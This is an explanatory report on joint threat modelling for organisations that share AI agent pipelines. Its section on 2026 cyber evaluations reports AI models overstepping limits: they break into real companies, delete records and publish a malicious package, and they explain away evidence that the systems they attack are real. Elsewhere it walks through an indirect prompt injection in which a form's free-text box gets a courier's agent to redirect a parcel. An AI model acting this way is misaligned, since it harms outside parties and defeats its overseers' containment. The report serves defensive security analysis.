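# Joint threat modelling between organisations that share AI agent infrastructure

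## Shared agent pipelines and the basics of threat modelling

In joint threat modelling, two or more organisations examine the connections between their computer systems for attacks and failures that could start on one side and harm the other. They do this before the connection goes live, while the design is still easy to change. The exercise extends ordinary threat modelling, which a company does on its own products. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) dates the structured form of that practice back more than 25 years. AI agents are a newer addition to these shared systems. Some companies now let their agents pass work to other companies' agents, and many run agents on a supplier's systems.

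An agent is a language model in a software loop. It plans a step, acts through a tool such as a database or a payment system, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a language model that answers one prompt and stops. An agent pipeline is a chain of agents, tools and data stores that together carry out a task. One agent might read an invoice, another compare it with the purchase order in a database, and a third pay it.

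### How organisations come to share a pipeline

Shared infrastructure is any part of a pipeline that more than one organisation relies on. The simplest case is two partners whose agents exchange messages, as when a retailer's agent asks a courier company's agent to collect a parcel. Several companies' agents may also call the same tool server, a program that offers them functions such as looking up customs tariffs. In other cases, a supplier runs agents for many customers. Reid and colleagues name Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock Agents among such products, and note that suppliers often send engineers to fit the agent to the customer's systems from the inside. These suppliers commonly hold access tokens, digital credentials that let one service act in another on a customer's behalf without the customer's password. Organisations may also share a test environment, where one party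 runs another's agent to see how it behaves before release.

Two protocols cover much of the traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for agents to find and use tools and data. The agent's software requests a list of available functions from an MCP server, and the server runs the ones the agent calls. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is a common format for one agent to delegate a task to another, possibly at a different company. The second agent's owner publishes an "agent card", a file describing what the agent can do and how to reach it. The first agent then sends a task and tracks its status until it gets a result.

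Messages and agent cards both contain ordinary prose, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish information from instructions. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which they place text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. They don't need access to the agent itself, because they can put the text in a web page, an email or a field in a partner's message. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

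### How common the sharing is

Deliberate links between agents were still unusual in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents, and found that coordination by design was "rare" even within a single company. Firms had many agents, but these mostly worked separately or interacted by accident through a shared calendar or codebase. When a firm did chain several together, one agent usually handed the whole case to the next, and often only one was active at a time. The sample was small (ten people are thanked in the acknowledgements for consultation on industry practice), and Reid and colleagues describe their findings as a snapshot of a fast-moving market.

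A newer measurement supports this. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards at the address where A2A expects them. They collected 310, or about one for every 116,000 domains. This is an undercount, perhaps by a lot, because companies can also exchange cards through a registry or by direct configuration, and partners who already have a contract have little reason to advertise. On the other hand, a public card shows that somebody put an agent online, but not that another company's agent ever called it.

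The protocol's promoters describe wider use. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 organisations "supporting" the standard, which can mean very little, and reported production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) gives a more informative example. Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, to the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to connect, so users can start a call or send a message through the assistant. The foundation hosts the protocol and has an interest in promoting it, but its example does identify two companies and a specific use.

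Reliance on suppliers looks far more widespread. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey in which the median enterprise runs three platforms for coordinating agents at once, partly because it does not fully trust any one vendor's security. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits in July. That figure is weak evidence of sharing, since one company may download the same kit many times and use it only on internal tools. Still, a company that uses agents today probably shares a supplier's platform with strangers, and probably does not yet have an agent that communicates with a partner's agent.

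### Threat modelling in four questions

A threat model is a record of what a system is, what can go wrong, what its makers will do about it and whether that was enough. This definition is based on four questions that Adam Shostack, a security engineer who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, worked out between 2006 and 2014. The team first asks "What are we working on?" to agree on a picture of the system, then "What can go wrong?" to list the threats. For each threat, it asks "What are we going to do about it?" At the end, it reviews the whole exercise by asking "Did we do a good job?"

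Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, chooses the wording of the questions carefully. Early versions used "you" instead of "we", which set consultants against engineers over security. Using "we" is harder between two companies, because they have to agree on what the joined system is before they can ask the other questions about it. "What are we going to do about it" allows for removing, reducing, accepting or transferring a risk. A company working alone can make that choice by itself, but if a company transfers a risk to its partner, the partner needs to know.

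Teams usually answer the first question with a data-flow diagram, which shows processes, data stores, outside parties and the flows between them. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on Microsoft's method, draws a process as a circle, a store as two parallel lines, an outside party as a rectangle and a flow as an arrow. It also gives rules for spotting a bad diagram. In its worked example, a system for collecting sales figures, the first draft has a database that nothing reads. The customer had never mentioned a reader, so the designers left it out and missed every threat that involved one. Designers can easily make the same mistake with an agent's memory store by leaving out a partner's agent that reads it.

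Dotted lines on the diagram mark trust boundaries. Shostack (2017), in *Threat Modeling*, places the boundary at the edge of what you directly control, while Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* places it between areas with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Shared agents need both senses, so a trust boundary here is a line in a system where data or control passes between parts that different people govern or that deserve different levels of trust. A crossing is a single flow of data, instructions or authority over such a line between organisations. The collection request that the retailer's agent sends to the courier is one crossing. If the courier also holds an access token for marking orders as collected in the retailer's database, that is another crossing and needs its own analysis.

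For the second question, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types. The examples below all concern the invented retailer and courier.

| Threat | Meaning | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Making a false claim of identity | A stranger sends the courier's agent a collection request while posing as the retailer's agent. |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone with access to the message channel alters the collection address on its way to the courier. |
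| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | A parcel vanishes, the retailer denies that its agent ever asked for the collection, and the courier has no signed record. |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people who should not have it | The retailer's agent attaches a customer's whole order history to a request that needed only an address. |
| Denial of service | Overloading or crashing a system | The retailer's agent gets stuck in a loop and sends so many requests that the courier's agent stops serving other clients. |
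| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one does not hold | A customer's sentence, copied into the retailer's request, gets the courier's agent to redirect somebody else's parcel. |

A list like this helps people who are new to the work. Microsoft staff who taught the method once asked people to brainstorm from a diagram, but found that some structure worked much better. In its current guidance, Microsoft adds that STRIDE can miss design flaws that teams will catch only by thinking like an attacker, and asks teams to challenge their own security assumptions.

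### How two sound models miss the same attack

Suppose the retailer and the courier each threat-model their own half well. The retailer's agent handles parcel redirects, which require a customer to log in, and returns, which a guest can request through a form. The form includes a box for the reason, which the agent copies into its message to the courier. The retailer's engineers have considered prompt injection in that box. Their own agent cannot redirect anything without a login, and they assume that the courier treats the reason as a note for the driver, so the worst outcome they foresee is a driver reading something rude.

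The courier's engineers have secured the channel so that only the retailer can use it. They know the retailer may ask for redirections, and they assume it has checked the customer before making any request. Their agent, also a language model, reads the whole message.

A thief opens a return and types into the box a sentence asking for a different parcel to go to a new address. The retailer's agent copies the sentence to the courier's agent, which reads it as a request from the retailer and redirects the parcel. This is an attack path, the ordered steps from an entry point to a harm, and it runs through both companies without breaking any control that either built. Each company's threat model contains no false statements about its own side but includes a wrong assumption about the other, and neither company was in a position to notice the error.

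Hernan and colleagues wrote twenty years ago that "frequently threats materialize only when systems are joined". They argued that in most such cases, joining the parts violates an assumption made by the designers of one part. Kohnfelder and Shostack likewise say that misunderstandings about responsibilities at boundaries are a common point of vulnerability.

The drawing conventions make the problem worse, because the 2006 method applies all six STRIDE questions to a process but only two, spoofing and repudiation, to an outside party. On the retailer's diagram, the courier's agent is an outside party. The retailer's engineers will ask whether someone could impersonate it and whether it could deny having received a request, but the method doesn't prompt them to ask what it might do with a note. A joint model redraws the agent as a process, so all six questions apply to it.

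The protocol will not fill the gap either. A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The caller sees a card, a task number and a series of states, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The retailer therefore cannot tell from A2A whether a language model reads the reason for a return, so somebody at the courier has to tell them.

The parties can bring this into the open with an assumption list, a table that records, for each crossing, what each party relies on the other to do and how that was checked. For the return request, the table would show two conflicting assumptions. The retailer relies on the courier to treat the reason as plain text, while the courier relies on the retailer to have vetted everything in the message.

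Hernan and colleagues advise caution about modelling both sides at once, because an attacker need not use your software or follow your protocol, and a detailed drawing of the other side tempts people to believe that it will behave as drawn. They consider an analysis complete when it has two models, each showing the other side only as an outsider. Their warning is sound, but those two models would miss the parcel theft. Analysts can show the partner's agent in detail in a joint model and still consider what happens if it does something else.

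Shostack's objection is about effort. He thinks security specialists, worried about threats that appear only in the whole system, examine more and more of it, and that a shrinking share of what they find is useful to the people doing the work. Microsoft similarly advises teams to limit the scope mainly to what they develop or directly interface with. This seems right, and it is a reason to keep the joint model small. It would cover the points where the organisations' systems connect and a step or two on either side, leaving the rest of each system to its owner.

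### Other checks that partners use

Companies that depend on one another already have ways of checking each other's security, but these differ from a joint threat model. The most familiar is the supplier questionnaire, in which a customer sends a supplier questions about its security and files the answers. Kohnfelder and Shostack describe such questionnaires as expensive and, in their experience, satisfying to neither side. A more specific weakness for shared agents is that only the customer asks questions, and they cover only the supplier. The courier could truthfully answer that it authenticates every request, and the retailer would still not know about the note.

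In a penetration test, hired specialists attack a system and report how they got in. The test has to wait until there is a system to attack, whereas a threat model can cover one that nobody has built yet. The client can normally authorise attacks only on systems it controls, so a test the retailer ordered would stop at the courier's network.

Joint testing means running the partners' agents together in a test environment to check the combined system. It could catch the parcel theft if someone thought to put a malicious sentence in the box, an idea that should come from the joint threat model. An incident rehearsal assumes the attack has already worked. Staff from both companies practise the response: who phones whom, who may cut the connection, and who cancels the access tokens if the person responsible is unavailable.

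## A test environment wrongly believed to be offline (2026)

In 2026, AI models broke into several real companies during security tests that were meant to have only fictional targets. Unlike in the parcel theft, no criminal was behind the break-ins. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had each tested models with the same outside company, Irregular, on machines that were connected to the internet when they should not have been.

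Irregular uses capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well unreleased models can hack. In each exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The laboratories switch off the safeguards that would stop a released model from attempting this, to see what the model can do without them. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, usually within 48 to 72 hours, according to its August 2026 post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

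Irregular invented the scenarios, including the names of the target companies, and built the networks they ran on. Anthropic supplied its model, Claude, and refers to the prompt as its own. In it, Anthropic told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access. This was false, and Anthropic attributes the error to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI (2026) reports that its models were told the same in tests that should also have been offline.

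### Months without an alarm

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. That was a different failure, since the environment really had been sealed, but it led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, involving six runs, four of them against the same organisation. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the victims. Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

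The earliest of these three incidents happened in April, about three months earlier. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach by the end of July had noticed nothing.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. The July search had covered only runs in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have gone online. Anthropic was still wrong about which machines were online, the same mistake it was investigating, so the search missed a set of transcripts from other connected runs. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. Software selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine more closely, and Claude found no further case as serious as the four.

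Anthropic gives the fullest account of the damage. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four runs. It took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. The model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

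Less is public about the other laboratories. Meta attributed its case to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. A person familiar with the matter told Mann that Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered the victim's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Google's case became public last. Its Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, reportedly without retrieving any information, according to Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

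### An open connection and an unlucky name

There were two separate mistakes. Every laboratory's case involved the open internet connection. The second mistake was that, for one exercise, Irregular had invented a target company whose name turned out to match a real domain, and some models attacked the real website. OpenAI's model and Claude Opus 4.7 both did so.

Irregular normally checks that no real domain matches an invented name, but this domain was obscure and the check missed it. Somebody could also register a matching domain after the check, so Irregular now wants to repeat it before each run. That is sensible, but the name mattered only because the environment had an internet connection. A model on a sealed network can't reach a real company even if it tries the company's address. With the connection open, Mythos 5 and the research model did harm without any matching name.

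Irregular's account differs from Anthropic's in tracing the problem to a single exercise. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's three July incidents in three different scenarios, unless Irregular means only the matching name. Irregular also stresses that the instructions gave the model the target's address inside the test network, and that nobody told the model to go anywhere else. Anthropic writes that its prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. These two statements are compatible, because a model that starts at the given address may look elsewhere if it gets stuck, unless it has been told not to.

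Irregular also defends internet access for some tests, arguing that real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may appear less dangerous than it will be after release. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, made the same argument to Bloomberg in an article that Claims Journal republished as *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). The argument has some merit, and the UK's AI Security Institute had made the same choice in a test of its own that also went wrong, described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). But the argument applies to tests that the parties have agreed to connect, so it can't justify an open connection in a test whose prompt stated that there was none.

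Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who criticised the lapse and called closing off the internet a matter of "basic control measures". An unnamed source told Semafor that Irregular had cut off access entirely until it had a new process for containing models. In November Lahav explained the fault more plainly than the post-mortem had. He said nobody had configured the isolation controls for these tests and cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Irregular fixed the fault on the day it learned of it, but the white paper it promised on safer testing still had no publication date.

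### From operational failure to recklessness

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its makers intend. Anthropic had told Claude that it was offline, and in its written reasoning Claude kept describing real systems as part of the simulation, which suggests that it had made an honest mistake.

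By September Anthropic had changed its view. It found that Claude had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task, which it calls recklessness. Anthropic also regretted drawing such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them.

Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. Anthropic's researchers took the outputs the model had received during its run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time.

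The researchers then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and edited the record to make the internet look more obviously real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. Only a flat statement that the machine it had contacted was live on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

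In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model, a research model, had stopped the attack by itself. When researchers replayed that run, the model continued the attack more than half the time.

These figures need some caution, because other language models graded most of the replays and simulated some of the responses. Anthropic is also assessing its own product, although METR has agreed to investigate independently. However, Anthropic has little reason to invent the September account, which is the less flattering of the two.

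The revision matters to anyone who shares a test environment because it shows that a sentence in a prompt can't substitute for a properly sealed network. Anthropic still believes such a network would have prevented all four incidents. The researchers also tried inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three steps of its own work followed the reminder.

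In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In these tests the environment was Irregular's. Anthropic now asks testers to state which systems are in scope and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction at least still applies if someone has misconfigured the network.

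### The missing row

Neither company has published an assumption list for these tests. Written with hindsight, the row that mattered might have looked like this.

| Crossing | The laboratory relies on Irregular to | Irregular relies on the laboratory to | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic from the test machines to the public internet | Block all of it, on every machine that the model can reach | Confirm that the test must run offline, say which safeguards are off, and list the permitted targets in the prompt | Nobody has checked |

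The last cell is the one that would have helped. To fill it in, someone uses a test machine to try to contact an outside server that one of the parties owns. If the request arrives, the environment is not sealed and the test does not start. The check takes minutes.

Mythos 5 got online with credentials that it found during the exercise. A tester who tried to connect only from the machine where the model started might have failed and wrongly recorded that the environment was sealed. The tester has to repeat the attempt from every machine the model could get into, using any credentials available in the scenario, and again whenever anyone changes the setup. Anthropic now wants partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model itself look for a way out beforehand, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it finds one.

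The open connection is also far easier to find than the damage. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read a thousand of those transcripts at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of finding at least one. Irregular puts the rate below one in 10,000 and adds that the trouble usually began late, often hundreds of steps into a run. The logs were full of suspicious activity because the models were supposed to be hacking. But the open connection was presumably there in every run of an affected exercise, whether or not the model used it.

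### Whether a session would have found it

Participants in a joint session would probably have put this crossing on the diagram. It is less clear whether anyone would then have run the check, which depends partly on what kind of mistake this was.

Anthropic calls it a misunderstanding, which suggests that the two companies had different ideas about the connection. Perhaps Irregular thought the exercise allowed internet access while Anthropic was writing a prompt that denied it. A joint session would have caught that quickly, because the companies would have given different answers to the same question. But Anthropic also writes that neither company knew about the misconfiguration, and Lahav's remark about unconfigured controls fits that account better. In that case, both companies would have written "offline", seen that they agreed, and moved on.

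The method is weak when both companies hold the same false assumption. The retailer and the courier held conflicting assumptions, so comparing them would have exposed the problem. Companies that share a false assumption see no conflict, and may leave the meeting more confident than before because each has the other's word for it. In that case, the session helps only if whoever runs it requires an entry in the last column and does not accept "the supplier confirmed this" as a check.

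Expertise would not have been enough either. The people involved were security specialists who already did threat modelling. Irregular writes that its own threat modelling, and its partners' work, had identified a malicious employee at a medium-sized company as a risk worth testing, and it built the exercise with the matching name around that risk at a fictional company. If anyone also modelled threats to the test environment, they did not find the open connection.

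Time is also a problem, because nobody will hold a workshop for a job due in 48 hours. It seems feasible to hold one session at the start of the partnership to settle which checks matter, and then run an automatic check before each job. Irregular's plans go some way towards this, since it intends to work with its customers to document each exercise's setup and assumptions. Several laboratories used the same supplier, so if one of them had insisted on seeing the result of a connection test, that might have spared the others.

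### Harm from the agent, to people outside the agreement

In this incident the agents did the harm themselves, without anyone having tampered with them or fed them malicious text. Threat models tend to focus on outside attackers, so organisations sharing a threat model also have to list each agent as a possible source of harm and ask what it might do if the intended way of finishing its task is blocked. The answer is fairly obvious for a hacking test with the safeguards off, once somebody asks. For the retailer's agent, the parties would have to consider what it might try if the courier kept refusing a collection. In *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate asks testers to model how agents could misuse tools, permissions or network access, and cautions them against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

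Listing the agent also shows that a laboratory depends on its partner in a way that a contract can easily hide. The laboratory can safely remove a model's safeguards only if the environment keeps the model contained, and the partner operates that containment. Meta had blamed Irregular's misconfiguration, but a US Senate (2026) letter questioned Meta's own containment and how it authorises reduced safeguards during tests.

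The victims had no part in the testing. One owned a domain that happened to match an invented name. Another ran a scanner that installs new software packages to check them for malware. Irregular says it has no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems or data, but that statement does not cover the companies the models broke into. Two partners who each look after their own interests could easily leave outsiders off the list, so someone in the session has to be responsible for adding them.

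The partners would also need to settle in advance who tells an outside victim about a break-in, and how soon. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of its three victims when it published its July account. Google learned of its case at the end of July and felt it did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed the break-ins in September, after a newspaper reported them. In the Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal, Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, said there may be other victims nobody knows about.

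## Access tokens and customer data held by a shared AI supplier

In the Irregular tests, laboratories sent their models to run on a supplier's machines. It is also common for a supplier's agent to work inside its customers' systems, using an access token that the supplier keeps for each customer. In August 2025 and spring 2026, thieves used tokens stolen from suppliers of this kind. In June 2025 a third supplier, Asana, found a bug that could have let its customers see one another's data.

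### How a token carries authority

When an employee connects a new tool to a Google work account, Google lists the permissions the tool requests and the employee approves them. Google then issues two credentials to the tool's supplier under a standard called OAuth. The access token lets the supplier open the employee's mail or files and typically expires after about an hour. The refresh token lets the supplier get a new access token when the old one expires. The supplier keeps both on its own servers so that it can call Google's services later, as Agarwal (2026) explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*.

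From then on, the supplier's software can do whatever the employee allowed. Google checks that the token is valid but can't reliably tell who is holding it. A thief doesn't need the employee's password or the code from their phone, because the employee already entered both when granting access. To use a refresh token, a thief also needs the supplier's app password, but the supplier may well keep that on the same servers.

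Refresh tokens let software work while people are away, so an agent can update a sales forecast at six in the morning without waiting for somebody to log in. The token therefore isn't tied to any one task, and it may keep working until somebody revokes it, long after the employee has forgotten the tool.

The customer will struggle to notice a theft, because its logs show an approved application reading data it has permission to read. Older connectors tended to follow a routine, such as copying new contacts every night. An agent writes its own queries depending on what people ask it to do, so there may be no routine to compare its activity against.

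### Drift: one supplier and more than 700 customers

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including a chat agent called Drift. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. From 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, a thief used Drift's tokens to copy those records. Google's investigators knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft may have affected, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

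Those investigators, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), give the fullest account in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. It begins after the thief had obtained the tokens. Salesloft was the party best placed to notice or prevent their theft, but it could see very little once they had left its servers, because the thief used them to access Salesforce directly.

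Salesforce accepted the stolen access tokens. The thief first counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases in each customer's database, then exported the records in bulk. The thief then searched the copies for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues think the thief mainly wanted these credentials. Nobody else could have observed the search because the records had already left Salesforce.

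The exports were visible in the logs, which survived even though the thief deleted the query jobs. Some requests came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and one of the thief's programs was labelled "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". A customer checking its own logs could have noticed this, but would have seen only one strange export, while Salesforce was in a position to see the same thing happening to hundreds of customers.

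Accepting Drift's token only from Salesloft's own server addresses would have blocked the requests sent through Tor, but not requests that a thief sent from inside Salesloft's servers.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed the app from its marketplace. Salesloft wrongly indicated at the time that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also held tokens for Drift's email feature and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. For up to eight days, some exposed customers had reason to think they were safe.

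### Context.ai and Vercel: a supplier nobody had hired

Context.ai is a small company that sells AI agents to businesses. In June 2025 it released AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose agents built documents and spreadsheets and could act in a user's other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself was not a customer, as Context.ai points out in its *Security Update* (2026).

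Trend Micro, a security company, traces the break-in to malware at Context.ai in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment, hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the environment down. It did not learn until April, partly from information Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens. Vercel's bulletin (2026) describes the rest of the attack path. The last column below is a judgement made with hindsight.

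| Step | Who could have seen it | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee gives the office suite full access to a work account at Google. | Vercel's administrators | Vercel, by blocking apps that no administrator has approved |
| A thief enters Context.ai's cloud environment and copies users' tokens. | Context.ai, which noticed the intruder but missed the copying | Context.ai |
| The thief uses one token to take over the employee's Google account. | Google and Vercel | Any of the three companies, by revoking the token first |
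| The thief moves into the employee's Vercel account and on to internal systems. | Vercel | Vercel, by demanding more proof than control of the Google account |
| The thief reads customers' environment variables. | Vercel | Vercel, or customers who had marked the values as sensitive |

Environment variables are settings that an application reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and keys to other services. Customers can mark a value as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading it back. The thief got values that were not marked this way, which Vercel calls "non-sensitive". These can still contain secrets, so Vercel told customers to replace any passwords and keys among them. It also warned that deleting a project or an account would not be enough, because the stolen keys would still work.

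Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls this a double supply chain attack because the thief went from a supplier to its user, then to that user's customers. Vercel says the attack affected a limited subset of its customers, plus a small number of accounts it found later, but gives no total. It also says the break-in at Context.ai may have affected hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, six months after disclosing it.

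The shutdown in March could not disable the tokens. Google accepts these tokens, so a copy still works after Context.ai has deleted the original. Someone had to revoke them at Google, but Context.ai didn't yet know that the intruder had any.

Vercel and Context.ai each emphasise the other's mistake in their notices, and both seem to be right. Vercel writes that the incident "originated with a compromise of Context.ai", while Context.ai writes that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant broad access.

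### The value of all the tokens together

A competent threat model at one of Drift's customers would have included the connection to Salesforce, perhaps as the risk that a thief who broke into Salesloft could read the customer's sales records. Salesloft's own model would surely have listed the risk that a thief who got its store of tokens could enter customers' Salesforce accounts. Both entries would have been correct, but each company could easily have ranked its own too low.

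Suppose, using invented figures, that breaking into the supplier costs a thief $100,000 and that one customer's records, including the odd password pasted into a support case, are worth $2,000. The customer concludes that nobody would go to the trouble. The supplier knows it holds 700 tokens but can't see what data they give access to, so it assumes names and phone numbers worth $100 per customer. That makes $70,000, which is also less than the break-in would cost. The stolen records would actually be worth 700 times $2,000, or $1.4 million.

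A break-in is generally worthwhile for an attacker when the number of customers multiplied by the value behind each token exceeds the cost of getting in. The supplier knows how many customers it has, and each customer knows the value behind its own token, so they can identify this threat only by combining their threat models. It gives the supplier a reason to split up what it stores, so that one break-in doesn't expose everything, and gives the customer a reason to remove passwords from its support cases.

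The supplier may also have less reason to find the true figure, because much of the loss falls on its customers.

Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth Hoarding Problem* makes the same point about the other case, describing a supplier with many long-lived, broad tokens as a "high-value token vault". Context.ai was a small company with a consumer product on the side, and a thief interested only in the company's own data might have ignored it. But its users' tokens provided a way into Vercel, which hosts other companies' applications.

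### Asana: a leak without a thief

Asana, which sells software for planning work, opened an MCP server on 1 May 2025 that let customers query their Asana data from other companies' AI apps, Lyons reported in The Register. On 4 June, Asana found a bug in the server that could have exposed data to users in other customers' accounts, according to UpGuard (2025), and took the server offline. The repair took nearly two weeks. Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, and the data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025).

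The bug in Asana's server could expose customer data without anyone stealing a token. When an employee asks an AI app about a project, the app calls Asana's server with a valid token. The server has to identify which customer the request belongs to and return only that customer's records. If that separation fails, the answer can include another company's work. Customers cannot see the code that keeps accounts apart, so only Asana was in a position to find the bug before it did any harm.

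A person who opened Asana and saw a stranger's project would probably report it. In this case a language model reads the records first. It might blend another company's figures into a summary without anyone noticing, or save them in its memory store, where they would stay after Asana had fixed the server. Security Boulevard advised customers to review their Asana logs. A careful customer would also have needed to search its own AI tools for other customers' data.

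It is easy for a threat model to leave out the possibility that one customer receives another's secrets. Customers think about losing their own data, and the supplier thinks about keeping accounts apart. Neither has much reason to ask what a customer should do if it receives somebody else's secrets, although this could happen to any customer of a shared server. The supplier would need to know which customers received what, and those customers would have to agree to look for the data and delete it.

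### What tighter controls would have changed

The usual remedies are narrower permissions, shorter token lifetimes and an inventory of who holds which tokens. They would have helped in different places.

Narrower permissions would have helped Vercel most. If the employee's token had allowed the suite only to create new documents, the thief probably couldn't have used it to take over the account. Narrower permissions would have helped less at Drift, because a sales chat agent needs contact details to do its job, and even a well-limited token would have exposed them. The agent's need for support cases is much less obvious, and blocking its access to them might have protected some of the passwords. In Asana's case, the user's own permissions apparently limited what could leak, so a company that had connected a junior employee's account risked less than one that had connected an administrator's.

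Agents make this remedy harder to apply. People buy an office agent because it can act across all their applications, and they can't easily predict which permissions future requests will need. Choosing "Allow All" is therefore understandable, though it is a bad solution.

Access tokens are often short-lived already, but the refresh token undoes much of the benefit. Limiting the refresh token's lifetime would stop a thief who steals one and waits too long to use it. That might have protected Vercel if the thief held the token for some weeks after March, but neither company's notice gives the date of its first use. It would have done little against the Drift thief, whose programs could probably export ten thousand records in minutes. A thief who still has access to the supplier's store can also collect new tokens as the old ones expire. Larsen and colleagues recommend session limits in Salesforce,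 but only to shorten a compromised session. Token lifetimes made no difference in Asana's case, because the tokens in use were valid and held by their authorised users.

An inventory prevents few breaches by itself, but it can save weeks in responding to one. If Context.ai had listed every token in the environment it shut down in March and assumed the intruder had copied them all, it could have warned its users about a month earlier. Vercel could have found the office suite on a list of apps connected to its employees' accounts. It has since published the app's identifier so that other companies can check for it. An inventory will usually miss credentials inside the data, such as passwords that people have typed into support cases. For this reason, Larsen and colleagues told Drift's customers to search their records for words such as "password" and "secret".

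### Whether any of this needed a joint session

The best argument against holding a joint session is that a company can do almost all of that alone. Arcade, which works on agent security, argues that the Vercel case came from a decades-old kind of failure and had nothing to do with prompt injection, MCP or a fault in a language model. The same is true of Drift, where the thief wanted only the tokens that came with the chat agent and had no use for the agent itself. On this view, the customers needed better supplier security and could have learned that without the expense of a workshop.

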